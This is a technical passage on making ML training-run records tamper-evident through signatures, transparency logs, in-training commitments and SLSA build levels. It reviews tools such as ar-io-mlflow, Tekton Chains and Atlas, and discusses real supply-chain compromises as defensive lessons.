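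Months later, an auditor can check both the saved copy and the live run:

```
cosign verify-blob --bundle run.sigstore.json \
  --certificate-identity EMAIL \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer ISSUER run.json
python freeze.py RUN_ID > live.json
cmp run.json live.json
```

The first command confirms that the expected person signed the saved copy. The others rebuild the record from the tracker and compare it with that copy byte by byte. They detect additions as well as edits, because the script lists every parameter and metric it finds. If the files differ, the auditor can look for the changed field and ask about it. Some differences are accidental, such as a number that lost digits when the team moved to a new database.

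A team that already signs its models can put `run.json` in the model's folder and sign everything at once. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) say in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that their format works with company certificates, a team's own keys or Sigstore, and they list training data sources and hardware as planned additions. Publishing the folder also publishes the run's settings.

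### ar-io-mlflow

The plugin ar-io-mlflow automates most of this procedure for MLflow. The developer kemp introduced it on Databricks' community forum as an open-source project. The vendor's *ar.io MLflow plugin* describes it as alpha software whose default settings favor easy evaluation over secure production use.

An engineer calls `ario_mlflow.anchor()` after logging the model and before the run closes. According to the vendor, the plugin hashes the model's files and saves a canonical payload in MLflow as `ario/payload.json`. The payload covers the run's parameters, metrics and file checksums, and refers to a separate proof for each logged dataset. The plugin then signs an envelope of about 500 bytes and uploads it to Arweave, a public network designed to store data permanently.

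The envelope contains the payload's SHA-256 digest, the run's identifier, the digest of the previous proof in the same series, the signing time and the signer's public key. The settings and metrics stay in MLflow, so an outsider who finds the envelope learns little about the model.

*Training Provenance* lists four checks for verifying a run later:

1. The envelope is available from the network.
2. The payload in MLflow still has the digest given in the envelope.
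3. The live run still produces the same canonical bytes as the payload.
4. The envelope's signature is valid.

Suppose someone with the database password changes the fine-tuning run's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001. The second check still passes because the payload is unchanged, but the third fails. If they also edit the payload to match, the third check passes and the second fails.

The vendor also publishes instructions for auditors who don't want to install the plugin. The instructions cover the envelope, the signature and the payload's digest but omit the comparison with the live run, so an auditor who followed only them would miss the changed learning rate.

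According to the vendor, the third check rebuilds the metrics from `run.data.metrics`, which in MLflow holds one value per metric, so the signature appears to protect the final loss but not the other 3,999 points on the curve. The vendor's list of rebuilt fields doesn't include tags, which is another reason to log the commit hash as a parameter.

If a run succeeds but its upload to Arweave fails, the plugin keeps the signed envelope locally and sets the tag `ario.verify_status` to `signed`. Nobody outside the team has seen this envelope, so the team could later discard it and sign a different one. The vendor advises teams to monitor for runs with this status.

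The vendor says an auditor can verify a model "long after your MLflow server is gone," but the auditor would need a separate copy of the payload. Without that copy, the envelope shows that someone signed a record with a certain digest, but not what the record contained. The vendor recommends backing up MLflow's artifacts independently.

A more serious weakness is that the plugin checks the signature against the public key inside the envelope. The vendor's *ar-io-proof* acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show whose key it is. An intruder who controls the MLflow server could alter the run, sign a new payload with a new key, upload a second envelope and point the run's tags to it. All four checks, as the vendor describes them, would then pass. The original envelope would remain on Arweave, but nothing in MLflow would lead an auditor to it.

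To prevent this, the team can give its public key and each envelope's transaction identifier to someone outside the team. Auditors should also run the checks themselves, because the plugin writes a result of `verified` into a tag, and anyone with edit permission can write the same word.

ar.io also offers an optional check by the operator of a gateway, a server that gives access to Arweave. *Operator Attestations* describes three levels: the operator confirms that the upload exists, computes a matching digest from the downloaded bytes, and verifies the upload's signature. The operator can then sign the result. This is independent evidence about the envelope and its date, but the operator doesn't see the MLflow run and can't tell whether it still matches.

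### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree to prove that they contain an entry, because sending the whole list would be slow for a large log. The tree combines digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The log's operator signs the root.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the tree used for logs of website certificates, and the same method works for runs. If *H* is the digest function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, the digests are

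leaf = *H*(0 ‖ entry) and parent = *H*(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child).

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry. For four runs with leaf digests *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the tree is:

```
          k
        /   \
       g     h
      / \   / \
     a   b c   d
```

To prove that the third run is in the log, the operator sends only *d* and *g*. The verifier computes *c* from the run's record, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h* to get *k*. If *k* matches the signed root, the record is in the log. An altered record would give a different root unless someone had found a collision in the digest function.

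The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many digests as the one below. A million runs need 20 levels, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, the proof is therefore at most

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes,

while a list of all the digests would take up 32 megabytes. Microsoft, which runs its own transparency service, has verifiers recompute the root themselves so that a bug can't make them accept a value the service supplied.

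The tree also lets a verifier check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the verifier saved *k*, the root for the first four runs, and the team then logs three more. If *l* is the digest that combines the new runs, the new root is *H*(1 ‖ *k* ‖ *l*). The operator sends *l*, and the verifier checks that *k* and *l* together produce the new root. If the operator had changed one of the first four runs, they would not. For a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

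An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. Both versions would pass all these checks, so Laurie and colleagues say users must treat the log as a trusted third party. One remedy is for independent parties, called witnesses, to compare the roots they receive. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes this arrangement for the programming language Go, whose log lists the digests of published modules. Sigstore released the second version of its log before adding witnesses, but NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now describes witnesses as part of that log.

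A company that doesn't want to publish anything about individual runs can keep its own tree and send only the root to an outside log each day. It can later reveal one run, with a short proof that the run was in the tree. It could also build a small tree from the fields of a single run, then show a customer the learning rate without the dataset's name. It would then need to hash each field together with a long random number, because otherwise the customer could hash common dataset names and look for a match.

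### Committing during training

A signature made after training can't reveal edits made before signing. The fine-tuning run lasts almost eight hours, and someone with database access could change its early entries while it is still running. The team can shorten this period by sending a digest of the record to an outside log or timestamp authority at regular intervals during training.

The first commitment, *c*₀, is the digest of the settings, the dataset's manifest and the starting weights. After every 1,000 steps, the script computes

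*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ metrics since the last commitment ‖ digest of the current checkpoint).

Each commitment includes the previous one, so nobody can replace an early value without changing all the later ones. If training starts at 09:05, the commitments go out at about 09:05, 11:01, 12:57, 14:53 and 16:49. The table compares them with a single signature at 16:54.

| Change to the record | One signature at the end | Commitment every 1,000 steps |
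|---|---|---|
| Learning rate edited a week later | Exposed | Exposed |
| Dataset entry replaced at noon during training | Missed | Exposed |
| Loss at step 500 lowered at 15:00 | Missed | Exposed |
| Loss at step 1,200 lowered at noon | Missed | Missed, because the next commitment is at 12:57 |
| Checkpoint from step 2,000 replaced at 15:00 | Missed | Exposed |
| Whole run invented the next day | Late timestamp | No commitments from the day of training |
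| False values sent by the training script | Missed | Missed |

The times of the commitments are also evidence. Eight H100s at full capacity need at least 46 minutes for 1,000 steps, so two commitments 20 minutes apart can't both be genuine. A long gap might mean the job crashed and repeated some steps. After a crash, the new process should continue the same series, and the next commitment should also cover the abandoned steps.

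Hashing the four checkpoints adds less than a minute to the run. A team that wants shorter intervals could commit to the metrics every 100 steps, or about every 12 minutes, and to the weights every 1,000 steps. The team has to keep the checkpoints, because comparing one with its commitment later requires the file itself.

Commitments also make random checks more reliable, because the auditor can wait for the last one before choosing which segments of training to repeat.

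### What signing can't fix

A signature preserves any false entries in the record, such as a wrong batch size logged by the training script. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model on the assumption that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. But signing early prevents a team from changing its account after an auditor asks for the scheduler's log, so the checks described earlier can test a fixed account. A separate platform can also sign facts that it observed itself.

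Signing does not reveal missing runs, because a team can train 40 models, log only three and sign those three honestly. Leaving runs out is harder if the team registers each one in an outside log before it starts, with its settings, its purpose and the next number in an unbroken sequence. If run 17 has no result, the auditor can ask what happened to it. The cluster's scheduler should block unregistered jobs, because otherwise registration depends on the honesty of the people it is meant to check.

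If each run is one entry in a Merkle tree, the proof for a run includes its position and the total number of entries. An auditor who receives three runs from a tree of 40 therefore knows that there are 37 others. The proof doesn't reveal runs on a cluster that the team never mentions.

Studio 11's *mlflow-falsify* (2026) describes an MLflow plugin for registering an evaluation in advance. A team using it writes a file that fixes the metric, the passing threshold, the dataset and the seed, and the plugin tags every run with the file's SHA-256 digest. Because users can edit the tag later, the team also needs to send the digest to an outside log before the run.

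Even a genuine early registration could describe a run that the team had already finished in secret. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the team registers. The team can't have used that seed earlier, and the auditor can repeat the first few steps to check that the run used it.

**Several signed versions.** A dishonest team could sign one record that lists a licensed dataset and another that lists pirated books, then show each customer the more convenient one. Both signatures would be valid. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard for transparency services, addresses this by having each statement identify its issuer and subject. Anyone with access to the service can then review everything an issuer has registered about a model. According to the RFC, such a service makes issuers accountable for dishonesty but doesn't prevent it.

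This works only if the customer looks for other versions and the team can't hide them under a different name or in another log. The customer should agree with the team in advance on one log, one signing identity and one identifier per run, and reject anything else. Finding every entry may take some work, because Sigstore removed the search index from the second version of its log and refers users to a separate monitoring program.

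**Stolen keys.** Anyone who steals the team's key can sign false records that look genuine. By default, ar-io-mlflow creates its signing key in the user's home folder, where any program running under that account, including the training script, can normally read it. A team should instead keep the key in a signing service or hardware device that returns signatures but never releases the key, and should limit which jobs can request signatures.

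Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by issuing a short-lived certificate for each signature after the person or job signing proves its identity. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to take over the account used to prove that identity, and the forged signature would appear in Sigstore's public log. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to monitor the log for uses of their own identity. Someone has to read the resulting alerts, preferably a person who can't sign runs.

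If a key is stolen, outside timestamps limit the damage. The team can announce when the theft happened, and verifiers can reject every signature timestamped after that. Earlier signatures remain usable because the thief can't obtain a timestamp for a past date. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the safe cutoff is the last date when the team demonstrably had sole control of the key.

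## Having the platform sign instead of the training job

Suppose the fine-tuning script holds a signing key and signs its own record when training ends. An engineer who wants to hide a dataset can add a few lines that replace the dataset's digest just before the script signs. The signature will be valid, because the false record and the key are in the same program. Every package the script imports can also use the key, as can anyone who breaks into the machine while the job is running.

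Moving the key to a hardware device prevents its theft, but the job can still have the device sign a false record. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck for people who run build systems, suggests testing whether an attacker who has fully taken over a job could produce an attestation that others trust. If the job can request signatures on anything, the attacker can. The system passes the test only if a program that the training code can't control writes and signs the record.

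### SLSA's build levels

Version 1.2 of SLSA grades build platforms by how well they protect provenance from the person whose code is running. SLSA calls that person the tenant. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts jobs and writes provenance. In the fine-tuning example, the engineer is the tenant, and the control plane is the orchestrator or scheduler that the cluster's administrators run.

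| Level | Main requirements | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | The platform automatically writes provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build Level 2 | The job runs on a hosted platform, whose control plane writes and signs the provenance | Changes after the build |
| Build Level 3 | The job's steps can't reach the signing key, and jobs can't influence each other | Changes during the build, by insiders, other tenants or holders of stolen credentials |

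According to SLSA, Level 1 provenance is trivial to forge. Forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. Level 2 therefore mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At Level 3, a forger would have to exploit a vulnerability that most attackers could not.

Level 3's isolation rules conflict with common practices on GPU clusters. One job must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another job uses, but training jobs often share a folder of tokenized data to avoid tokenizing it again. The platform also must not allow remote access that could influence a running job unless it records every interaction as a parameter, but many research clusters let engineers log in to a machine during their job. To meet Level 3, a platform would have to block these logins, give each job a fresh environment, and treat tokenized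 data as an input with its own digest.

Even Level 3 provenance can be weak evidence of what data a model trained on. The dataset's digest belongs in the list of dependencies, which SLSA lets the tenant supply at both Level 2 and Level 3. A platform could therefore meet Level 3 and still sign whatever dataset digest the training script gave it. SLSA asks platforms to document which fields come from tenants, so an auditor should read that documentation before relying on the digest.

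The tenant may also supply the digest of the output. Requiring the platform to compute it would achieve little, because a job can download a finished checkpoint and copy it to the output folder. The platform would then correctly record that the job produced the file, even though the job trained nothing. Level 3 allows jobs to use the network and to send work to machines outside the platform, so a small job on a hosted service could send the training to an unrelated GPU cluster, wait for the checkpoint and receive Level 3 provenance for it. An auditor can catch this by reading the code at the recorded commit and checking whether the job had enough GPU time to train the model.

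### Client, server or orchestrator

A signature is only as good as the signer's view of the facts. The table compares the programs that could sign a training record.

| Signer | Observes directly | Receives from the training script | SLSA Build level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging client inside the script | Anything in the program's memory | Everything, since the script controls the client | 1 at most |
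| Tracker's server | The account, the arrival time of each entry, the contents of uploaded files | Settings, metrics, commit, dataset references | 1 at most |
| Orchestrator or separate observer | The container image, the parameters it passed, the files it delivered, start and end times, final status | Metrics, and any data or settings that the script obtains for itself | 2 or 3, depending on the platform |

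**The logging client** could record more than any other signer, but its signature is the weakest evidence. The ar-io-mlflow plugin signs as a logging client, because the engineer calls it inside the training script. Its signature can't raise the run above Level 1, however well the team protects the key, because Level 2 requires the control plane to write the provenance.

The tracker's server would be a better signer, because the engineer wouldn't control its key. The server can also record when each entry arrives. If a run's 4,000 losses arrive within one minute, someone either uploaded a run saved offline or invented the numbers. A forger could send them slowly over eight hours, but would have to start at least eight hours before anyone needed the record. The server can also hash an uploaded checkpoint, which shows that the file existed at that time. But the server doesn't run the training,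 so its signature alone wouldn't meet Level 2, which requires the data in the provenance to come from the build platform.

A tracker can also point to a record that its own users can't change undetected. Red Hat's *Store immutable AI evaluation records* (2026) describes EvalHub, a tool for evaluating models. A team can have EvalHub push a job's result files to a container registry, which identifies them by SHA-256 digest. EvalHub then writes the digest to MLflow. But the software that runs the evaluation also supplies the files, so if it produces false results, the registry preserves those. A team could store an exported training run in the same way, with the same limitation.

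**The orchestrator** observes its own actions, so the strength of its record depends on how much work the team gives it. If it passes the script a path such as `/data/train`, it can sign the path but not the data behind it. A stricter arrangement for the fine-tuning run would work like this:

1. The platform fetches the code at a named commit, the dataset and the starting weights, and compares the last two with their SHA-256 manifests.
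2. It gives the job read-only access to these files and blocks its network connection.
3. The script logs to the tracker offline, and the platform uploads the run afterward.
4. When the job ends, the platform hashes the output folder and signs the provenance.

With the network blocked and no other storage attached, the job could have read only the recorded files and whatever was in the container image. That is much stronger evidence than a list of datasets logged by the script. The metrics would still come from the script. On a Slurm cluster, administrators can do the last step in an epilog, a script that runs after each job. The signing key should be on a machine that the engineers' jobs can't reach.

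Some teams connect their own GPU machine to a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. SLSA's requirements apply only to the service if it writes all of the provenance. If the GPU machine writes or contributes to the provenance, they apply to that machine too. A computer under an engineer's desk that supplies the dataset's digest therefore doesn't inherit the service's SLSA level.

### Tekton Chains and the omlmd demonstration

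Tekton is an open-source system that runs pipelines on Kubernetes, the software that many clusters use to manage containers. Its add-on Tekton Chains watches for finished runs, then writes and signs provenance for each one. Chains runs separately with its own signing key, so the training code never needs one.

*Demo 3* is a tutorial from omlmd, a project that stores models and their metadata in container registries. The tutorial applies Chains to a machine-learning model. A short Python script loads data, trains a model, computes its accuracy and pushes the model to a registry. Chains then adds a signature and an attestation, and a user can verify both with the public key.

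Code that appears to be for this demonstration dates from July 2024, and the project index Ecosyste.ms has a copy of its instructions. The run produces one attestation for the training task and another for the whole pipeline. The pipeline's attestation also contains each task's results, and a reader can find the exact dataset in it. The dataset's name suggests it is Iris, a teaching example with measurements of 150 flowers, so the demonstration didn't test the method on anything large.

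For simplicity, the developers signed with a long-lived key and did not use Sigstore's transparency log. Teams using Tekton Chains may also skip the log without meaning to, because uploads to it are off by default, according to an older edition of Red Hat's *Using Tekton Chains for OpenShift Pipelines supply chain security*. Setting `transparency.enabled` to `true` turns them on.

Chains signs some facts that it observed and some that the job reported. In Tekton's *Getting Started Supply Chain Security*, the sample provenance for a container build includes the images that ran each step, the commands, the parameters, the times and the final status. Chains can get these from Tekton itself. But the build's steps write the digest and address of the finished image into result fields, and Chains copies them from there.

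The code version can arrive the same way. Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* includes an example step called `dummy-clone` that prints a repository address and a commit hash without downloading any code. A dishonest engineer could do the same in a training pipeline. Tekton advises teams to take these values from a version-control task, so that the reported commit is the one the task fetched. This protects against the team's own engineers only if someone else controls that task.

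The sample provenance in the getting-started guide also leaves out an input. The build downloads Alpine Linux 3.22 as its base, but the provenance lists digests only for the two images that ran the steps. One of the recorded commands includes Alpine's name and version, which aren't enough to identify the exact file. A training script that downloads its own dataset would leave the same gap. The sample does mark its lists of materials and parameters as not known to be complete.

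Anyone who copies the guide should check that the statement has a subject. The one the guide prints has none, so a verifier would have no digest to compare with the finished image. The guide's verification command turns that comparison off and reports "Verified OK." The signature is valid, but a customer with a downloaded checkpoint couldn't tell from such a statement whether it described that file.

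On a hosted cluster with a well-protected key, Chains is a reasonable way to reach Level 2. For Level 3, the platform would also have to isolate jobs from each other and verify the commit itself.

### Atlas

Kubeflow already records pipeline steps from outside the training script, but it doesn't sign the records. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs built Atlas to sign a record of each step. Atlas runs in a sidecar, a container alongside the one doing the work. The sidecar reads Kubeflow's metadata interface to find out which steps ran, with which parameters and artifacts. It also computes its own digest of each artifact that enters or leaves the pipeline, so it doesn't have to accept one from the script.

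Atlas then writes a manifest in the format of C2PA, a standard first used to show where photographs and videos came from. It signs the manifest and sends it to an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which stores entries in a Merkle tree. The extended log checks the signature and the recorded measurements before accepting an entry. Each manifest contains the digests of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data.

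Atlas can also check an input just before a pipeline uses it. It confirms that the expected party signed the input's record and that the file has the expected digest. It then checks that the earlier steps ran as planned and traces the input's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires. A team could therefore discover an altered dataset before using any GPU time on it.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines. One took BERT, a small language model, from its pretrained weights through to deployment. The other trained BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. These rerankers were based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, and each training example contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant text.

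Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time in every test, mostly from creating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. The paper calls these tests preliminary and gives only upper limits, without times for individual runs. If the same limit held for the fine-tuning run, Atlas would add at most 37 minutes to its 7.7 hours. That is a large extrapolation, because the run trains a bigger model on eight GPUs and the paper leaves training across several protected machines to future work.

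Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies, but they report no experiment with a dishonest training script. A script that downloads extra data straight into memory might never create an artifact for the sidecar to hash. Atlas also depends on Kubeflow's metadata interface, so it may have to change if Kubeflow removes ML Metadata as planned.

### OpenLineage and Dell's design

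Atlas suits teams whose whole pipeline runs in Kubeflow. OpenLineage, an open standard for recording jobs and the datasets they use, is meant to work with any framework or programming language. *From Gradients to Governance*, a slide deck on tracking lineage for PyTorch models, shows records from MLflow and Kubeflow going into Marquez, a popular server for OpenLineage data, so a reader can search one lineage graph instead of two. According to the slides, OpenLineage records events after execution, so it can't stop a job from breaking a rule.

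At an OpenSSF event on October 6, 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell presented a design that adds signatures and enforcement. Marquez collects the lineage, and adapters bind events from OpenLineage and MLflow into signed attestation tokens. The tokens follow RATS, an internet standards effort for how a machine provides evidence about its hardware and software so that someone else can decide whether to trust it. SLSA provenance and Sigstore signatures cover the finished model.

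In an end-to-end evaluation, the pipeline used attestations to decide whether work could proceed, made reproducible decisions about which models to promote, and detected stages that were unverified or out of order. A stage would be out of order if, for example, someone released a model before its safety tests finished. Neither MLflow nor OpenLineage alone offers these three abilities.

Dell doesn't appear to have published slides, code or measurements, and the talk's abstract gives no figures for cost, scale or detection rates. The abstract also doesn't specify where the adapters run, which largely determines how far their signatures can be trusted. An adapter inside the training script would be as easy to feed false values as any other logging client. An adapter on a separate server would be harder to tamper with, but it would still receive the loss and learning rate from the script. Binding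 an MLflow event to a machine in a known state makes the event's origin more certain but doesn't make its numbers more accurate.

### When the platform is compromised

Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an intruder on the platform can get valid signatures for a poisoned model. Within weeks of their warning, the same thing happened with ordinary software. They cite an earlier case in 2026, in which attackers used the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a version that stole credentials.

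SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) analyzes a clearer example, an attack on the JavaScript project TanStack on May 11, 2026. The attackers proposed a code change, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges. That code planted files in a cache that TanStack's release job later loaded. From inside the job, the attackers copied its identity token for Sigstore, then used it to sign and publish 84 malicious package files. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

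The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Several reports said that the packages had Level 3 provenance, but SLSA says the platform met only Level 2. A Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack by isolating the cache and keeping the signing identity away from the job.

The same method could work on a training cluster. An intruder who controlled a minor job could alter a shared cache of tokenized text, and the next training job would use the altered text. That job's provenance would still correctly list the commit, the container image and the original dataset.

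Both release jobs had ended in failure, yet new packages appeared. Standard verification tools don't check for this mismatch, but SLSA estimates that an alert for it would have exposed the attack within minutes. An auditor of a training run should likewise check that the platform recorded the job as successful, and ask for an explanation if a released checkpoint came from a failed job.

Level 3 protects the platform from its tenants, but not from its administrators or from an intruder with their access. On GitHub, for instance, developers reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that they can't edit, so everyone has to trust whoever controls it.

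#### Separate operators and several signers

Dividing the work between organizations can reduce this risk. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends tying each claim to the identity of whoever makes it. It argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would then have to compromise several parties, such as the training infrastructure and the service behind the signing keys. The TanStack attackers only had to take over one job, and Sigstore issued certificates to it as usual.

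A second organization adds more protection if it has evidence of its own. A cloud provider, for example, can use its billing records to sign a statement of how many GPUs it supplied and for how long, and an intruder in the team's cluster can't change those records. For the same reason, it's better if the tracker and the cloud provider have different owners. That is no longer guaranteed, because the cloud provider CoreWeave now owns the tracker Weights & Biases.

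Several signers are much harder to corrupt than one, provided that they are independent. If an intruder has probability *p* of controlling any one signer, the probability of controlling all *n* of them is

*pⁿ*.

If *p* is 2 percent, that probability is 1 in 2,500 for two signers. The real probability is often much higher, because signers tend to share software, administrators or passwords. SLSA warns that if independent rebuilders all run the same pipeline software, one flaw may let an attacker compromise all of them.

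Two platforms can each tokenize the raw documents and sign the resulting digest. They can't repeat the training exactly, so the signers have to observe the same run from different places. For the fine-tuning run, the storage service could sign the digests of the files it delivered, and the scheduler could sign the job's hours and machines. The orchestrator could sign the container image and parameters, and the tracker's server could sign the arrival times of the metrics. The formula doesn't apply directly because each service signs different facts. An intruder who controls only the storage service can still lie about the dataset, but the lie has to be consistent with the other records. For example, someone should investigate if the storage service reports 2.1 billion tokens but the job ran long enough to process four times as many.

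With hardware attestation, the processor runs the job in isolated memory, measures the software, and signs the measurements with a key that the machine's administrator normally can't extract. Atlas uses Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which such protection added less than 10 percent overhead to running models like Llama 2. But Atlas protects transfers between the processor and the GPU without fully attesting the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic in large training runs. It also does not cover physical attacks on the machine. The measurements identify the software but don't show whether it recorded its data correctly. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware attestation promising, but wrote that it did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

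### Choosing a signer

Level 1 is enough if the team worries only about honest mistakes. The orchestrator should write the record automatically. The training script can sign it, because nobody is trying to misuse the key and the signature will still reveal accidental edits. Making the record complete is a better use of the team's time than protecting the key.

Protecting against a dishonest employee requires a signer that the employee doesn't control. Level 2 will deter most people who value their jobs, and Level 3 is worth the effort for a model that could do serious harm if someone planted a backdoor in it. The people who administer the platform should not also train models on it. The team should deliver the data and block network access as described above, and verifiers should reject any checkpoint that lacks the platform's signature.

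The platform's signature won't help if the employee puts the dishonest step in the training code, because the platform will correctly record the commit and run it. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track for this problem. Its attestations describe how a change entered the repository, including which reviews the project required and who took part. A verifier can then require that a second person approved the training code. According to SLSA, someone who takes over the repository would still have to meet these requirements before customers accepted the result.

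No SLSA level protects a customer from a dishonest company. The company employs the engineers and the administrators, and if it owns the cluster, it also controls the signing key. Its Level 3 provenance is then self-reported, just as the training script's signature was. SLSA suggests that customers can use their contracts to require certification by an outside auditor.

The customer needs evidence from parties that the company doesn't control. A cloud provider can sign a record of the GPU hours, an outside log can date each commitment during training, and an auditor can choose which segments of training to repeat. Hardware attestation would add further evidence where it covers the GPUs. The customer has to arrange all of this before training starts, because none of these parties can later vouch for something it didn't observe. For a model that already exists, the customer can still compare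 the company's record with its checkpoints and the scheduler's log, and should ask the cloud provider directly for the usage records.
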